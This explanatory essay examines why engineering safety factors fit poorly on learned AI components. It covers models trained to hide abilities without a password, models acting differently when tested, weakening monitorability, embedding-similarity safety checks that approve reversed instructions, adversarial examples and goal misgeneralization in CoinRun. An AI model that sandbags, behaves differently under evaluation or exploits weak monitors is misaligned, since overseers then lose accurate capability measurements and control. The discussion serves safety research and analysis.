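When testing for capabilities, testers can try to get a result that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. In 2024 Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover it. Those models had learned a simple form of concealment and did not resist the training, so a capable model with a reason to hide something might be harder to expose.

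Evidence from outside the model's test answers also helps. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based partly on its performance on one such task and partly on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. People who work with a model every day see it in real use, so their evidence depends less on the model's behaviour in tests. But it depends more on the developer, because they work for the company and it had the chance to edit METR's summary.

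Another approach is to change the component. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, encourages the model to act the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema calls this property *evaluation invariance*, and steel has it by nature. To check a model for it, the developer must compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour when it doesn't think it is being tested, which still requires realistic tests or observations from real use.

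Those observations may be getting harder to make. Developers often have one model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties this monitoring relies on were weakening in AISI's tests of new models, some faster than they had expected.

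## Failures with no scale to measure a margin on

A component that adapts to its test invalidates a measurement that would otherwise make sense. Other failures occur without an attacker and without the component reacting to being tested, and for these it is hard to find something worth measuring. They violate the conditions of common scale, consistent direction and small enough errors.

### Distances that ignore meaning

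If neighbouring pixels in the grey picture of 10,000 pixels typically differ by 0.05, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel moves it a distance of 0.05 × √10,000 = 5. Nobody would notice that shift, yet the child far down the road, in the earlier example, moved the picture by only 1. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) also notes that one-pixel shifts are subtle to people but large by any of the usual pixel measures. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change of length 19 to a photograph of a goldfinch replaced the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length left it a goldfinch.

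Networks are sensitive to such shifts. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each picture, rotating it by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to about a tenth of its width. When a picture counted as correct only if the network got it right in every position, accuracy fell from 93 to 3 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 76 to 31 percent on ImageNet. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed how leading models of the time represented about 40 percent of test pictures. With their remedy, one-pixel shifts fooled the models under 5 percent of the time.

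In text, adding one word to a question can make a correct answer wrong. Madrid is a correct answer to "What is the capital of Spain?" but not to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted negations like this into questions that eight language models had answered correctly. The models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases, and more often when they were more confident. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40 percent. A certificate that guaranteed the same answer after any one-word edit would guarantee this mistake, just as a certified radius that is too large would guarantee the same output for inputs that need different ones.

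Developers often compare texts by their *embeddings*, the long lists of numbers a network turns them into, instead of by their words. The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which a sentence and a near-copy with "very well" added have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two raises the similarity to 0.98.

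Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check that accepts a rewritten instruction if its similarity to the original is at least 0.60. One instruction was to withhold a study drug from anyone who reports chest tightness. Changing "withhold" to "administer" reversed the instruction, but the similarity was still 0.96. Dividing this by 0.60 gives a "safety factor" of 1.6, which is higher than an airliner's. The check caught none of the 56 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning.

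The check failed because changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful rewrite may replace nearly every word. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine embedding set-ups rated the paraphrase as more similar to the original 79 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Embeddings therefore contain some information about meaning. But the samples were small, and an attempted repair that also took shared words into account didn't hold up. When Frias tested it on two sets of texts that hadn't been used to fit it, it scored 75 percent on one and only 53 percent on the other.

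### Looking for a better distance

A designer can measure some changes in physical units. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) proposes using quantities such as the angle of a rotation or the length of a shift. If a car's camera mount can slip by 2 degrees and the network first fails at 7 degrees, the safety factor is 3.5, which means much the same as it does for a rod. A tester can check a few such quantities almost exhaustively, which is impossible with 10,000 separate pixels. The tester also has to check the small angles, because Engstrom and colleagues found that a network's error can rise, fall and rise again as a picture turns. This approach covers only the changes someone has listed, and some changes, such as a carnival costume, can't be measured in physical units.

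A more general approach is to train a network to judge how similar two pictures look to people. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that small, deliberately chosen changes can also fool these learned measures, including the popular LPIPS and DreamSim. Researchers have built versions that are harder to fool, but these can still be wrong about which changes matter, and a designer would need to test them about as carefully as the car's own network.

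There is also a limit to how good any such distance can get, because building a perfect one is as hard as solving the original task perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance that always puts two inputs with the same right answer closer together than two with different right answers. Anyone who had it could label every new picture correctly by comparing it with one labelled picture of each kind and copying the label of the nearest.

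Gilmer and colleagues prefer to start from the situations a system will face. They looked for a real system whose attackers had to make changes that people couldn't detect, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches are willing to crop the video to evade detection, and anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Wind can also knock signs over, so the car has to handle a missing sign no matter how large its network's certified radius is.

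We can sensibly ask how much rotation or camera noise a network can withstand, and better measurement can answer that question. But the question is malformed when applied to changes in *meaning*, because a network that keeps the same answer after the meaning changes has usually failed.

### Errors close to almost everything

Even where distance between inputs is well defined, a component can have failures close to nearly every input. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies this with an artificial task. Each input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the network has to decide which sphere the point is on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions, so each point is a list of 500 numbers.

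A network trained on 50 million random points made no errors on 20 million more. Yet searching outward from random points on the inner sphere turned up an error at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is geometric:

1. On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1. A typical coordinate is therefore only about 1/√500, or 0.045.
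2. Pick any point as the north pole. Height above the equator is then just one coordinate, so nearly all of the sphere lies close to the equator.
3. To keep errors as far as possible from everything else, they should all sit together in a cap around the pole.
4. For the cap to contain 1 percent of the sphere, it has to reach down to 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, a height of about 0.104.
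5. Most points are near the equator, so on average the edge of the cap is only about 0.1 away.

In *n* dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √*n*

This bound has the same form as the certified radius from smoothing, σΦ⁻¹(*p*), with σ = 1/√*n*. But the certified radius is a guaranteed minimum for one picture, while this bound is an upper limit on an average. Changing the network can raise that limit only if it also lowers the error rate.

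| Error rate | Greatest average distance, 500 dimensions | Greatest average distance, 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.023 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.037 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.233 | 0.052 |

Doubling the distance from 0.104 requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained three quite different kinds of network on this task, and all came close to the ceiling.

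One of the three was a simple network whose decision boundary depends on 500 coefficients. After training on a million points, it also made no errors in 20 million tests, although most of its coefficients were outside the range required for perfect classification. The effects of the wrong coefficients cancelled out on a typical point. With unlimited training data, the same network got every coefficient right and classified every point correctly, so the problem isn't inevitable even on spheres.

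Random disturbances seldom hit such rare errors, so the result matters mainly for worst-case changes. A long record of passed tests is poor evidence of a large margin against those changes. A designer who inferred from 20 million successes that the nearest failure was about as far away as the next data point would have overestimated the distance by a factor of 7.

### Whether pictures behave like spheres

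Photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues found that the result doesn't carry over neatly to them. For handwritten digits, they constructed a set of errors that covers 1 percent of pictures, yet the average distance from a picture to the set is 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 percent, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, about a fifth of what is geometrically possible.

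*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) made a similar comparison for CIFAR-10. It looked for a set of errors that covers about 14 percent of pictures but stays as far as possible from the rest. Only 29 percent of pictures were within the conventional distance of this set. The best-known robust network of the time had a slightly lower error rate, but attacks within that distance succeeded on 53 percent of pictures. The argument in *Adversarial Spheres* therefore can't explain most of that network's weakness.

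More recently, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also attributed much of the problem to the networks, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, but real pictures of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways. They estimated that the pictures an ordinary network confidently classifies as "cat" vary in about 3,060 ways. Most of those pictures look like noise to a person. A region with so many dimensions comes close to almost every picture. Among 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions were more robust.

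*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the images of at least one class are concentrated in a tiny part of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found this concentration in all three image collections they measured. It doesn't guarantee robustness, because the classes must also be far enough apart. When the researchers put their measurements into a theorem that predicts unavoidable errors, they got a negative lower bound on the probability of such an error, which is uninformative because probabilities are never negative.

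They nevertheless found that networks became easier to fool at higher resolution. For one network, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90 percent of pictures fell tenfold as the pictures grew from 64 to 400 pixels wide. But a picture 400 pixels wide has 39 times as many pixels, so the total distance roughly doubled. Whether the margin shrank or grew depends on the unit. (Simply enlarging a picture together with its disturbance would have multiplied the distance by 6.25, so attacks did get easier in that sense too.)

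*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust image recognition is impossible. That seems right. The distance to the nearest error is meaningful, and attacks can bound it from above and certificates from below. Better measurement would show how small this margin is, but increasing it requires a better network.

### Hard tasks, easy tasks and a single score

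Capability headroom assumes that a model's capability is a single quantity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls capabilities "jagged" because they vary so much between tasks that one measure can hardly capture them. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions. People solved 96.1 percent of them, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 percent. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Newer models may do better on these puzzles and still fail at something else that people find easy.

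An average score can hide a dangerous skill as well as a weak one. Suppose a score of 60 or more in any of five skills would be dangerous, and a model scores 20, 25, 30, 35 and 90. Its average of 40 suggests a safety factor of 60/40, or 1.5, but the factor for the fifth skill is 60/90, or 0.67.

Developers can use the smallest safety factor, as engineers do for a beam, and their separate thresholds for weapons and automated research are a step in that direction. But this covers only the risks someone has thought to list, and the designers of the Tacoma Narrows bridge had not listed flutter. A model's ability can also be uneven within a single skill. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can be good on average and still fail on a prompt that looks much like one it handled well. In the same way, a model that seems too incompetent on average to be dangerous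 can still be skilled on some prompts.

A model's skills also combine with its user's. Suppose a harmful project has five steps, and a model succeeds at four of them 90 percent of the time and at the fifth 10 percent of the time. Its chance of completing the project is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7 percent. If its user can do the fifth step without help, the chance rises to 66 percent. The model hasn't changed, so how much capability is dangerous depends partly on who is using it. A better evaluation would measure the steps separately and test the model together with people of different backgrounds.

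### Sudden jumps in ability

Headroom is most useful if capability grows smoothly enough to forecast. Researchers call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and it appears suddenly once models reach a certain size. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from pass-or-fail scoring, and that a continuous measure would show steady, predictable improvement.

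Suppose a task has ten steps and succeeds only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent, the success rate is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per step, in the left-hand column, rises steadily, while success on the whole task, in the right-hand column, stays near zero and then rises sharply. Suppose the model becomes dangerous when it completes the whole task half the time, which takes an accuracy of 93.3 percent per step. A model at 80 percent per step completes the task 10.7 percent of the time. Its safety factor is 50/10.7, or about 4.7, if the developer divides task success rates, but only 93.3/80, or about 1.2, if the developer divides per-step accuracies. The second figure is the more useful warning, because a fairly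 small improvement in each step would use up the margin.

But finer scores don't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the probability models gave to the correct choice in multiple-choice exams began to climb only once *training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic, on which jumps remain. It also criticises the measure that Schaeffer and his co-authors used to detect jumps. By that measure, four models of increasing size that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would not count as showing emergence, although a developer who expected the score to keep doubling would have forecast 40 percent for the last one.

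*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures in small models. According to that paper, Schaeffer and his co-authors accepted that some jumps might be real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

Schaeffer and his co-authors seem right that pass-or-fail scoring exaggerates jumps, which is reason enough for developers to record finer scores. But a single dangerous skill that does jump is enough to make a forecast fail. Training loss could be a better scale in such cases because it falls fairly predictably as developers add computing power. However, nobody knows at what loss a new ability will appear until some model has acquired it. Developers can then measure how far other models are from that loss, provided the models' losses are comparable.

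### Strong components with the wrong goal

A crane with a safety factor of 5 can still lower its load in the wrong place, and a stronger cable wouldn't prevent that. A learned component can likewise be very good at pursuing something its developers didn't intend.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The researchers then put it in random places. The trained player still dodged obstacles competently, but it ran to the end of the level and often missed the coin. In training, reaching the end had earned the same reward as collecting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

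Abstention offers little protection here. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. This improved results, but agents that decided when to ask based on their internal state asked only after making a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin, so a coin in a new place would not register as unfamiliar.

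More skill can make a wrong-goal failure worse. If reaching the wrong place caused damage, a clumsy player that falls into lava in 60 percent of levels would cause damage in the other 40 percent, while one that has learned to avoid lava might cause it in 95 percent. This example is hypothetical, since nothing in CoinRun does real damage. But it shows that skill fails the condition of consistent direction, because an improvement that helps a player with the right goal makes one with the wrong goal do more damage. It therefore makes no sense to ask how large a margin of skill would protect against a wrong goal.

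### Measuring how often it goes wrong

Measuring the rate of bad behaviour seems to restore a scale for the margin. If a developer can tolerate one failure in 1,000 levels and measures one in 10,000, the safety factor is 10. A lower rate is always better if the failures are equally serious.

But a failure rate applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. Suppose a player collects the coin in all 100,000 test levels, each with the coin at the end. The developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000, which gives a safety factor of at least 33. When *CoinRun (2023)* tested a trained player on levels with the coin elsewhere, the player got it in only 59 percent of them. That 41 percent failure rate gives a safety factor of about 0.002.

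The 59 percent also reveals little about the player's goal. A comparison player got the coin in 55.5 percent of levels, and the paper considers it plausible that the trained one did slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A player that runs to the end will often pick up a coin on the way by accident. To tell the goals apart, a tester has to create situations where they lead to different actions, such as a coin just off the direct route. (A model that recognises such a situation as a test adds a further complication.)

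Varied training conditions help for the same reason. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed at random in the last 20 percent of each level, and the player then learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Another million levels with the coin at the very end would have reduced the statistical uncertainty about the failure rate but could not have shown which of the two goals the player had learned.
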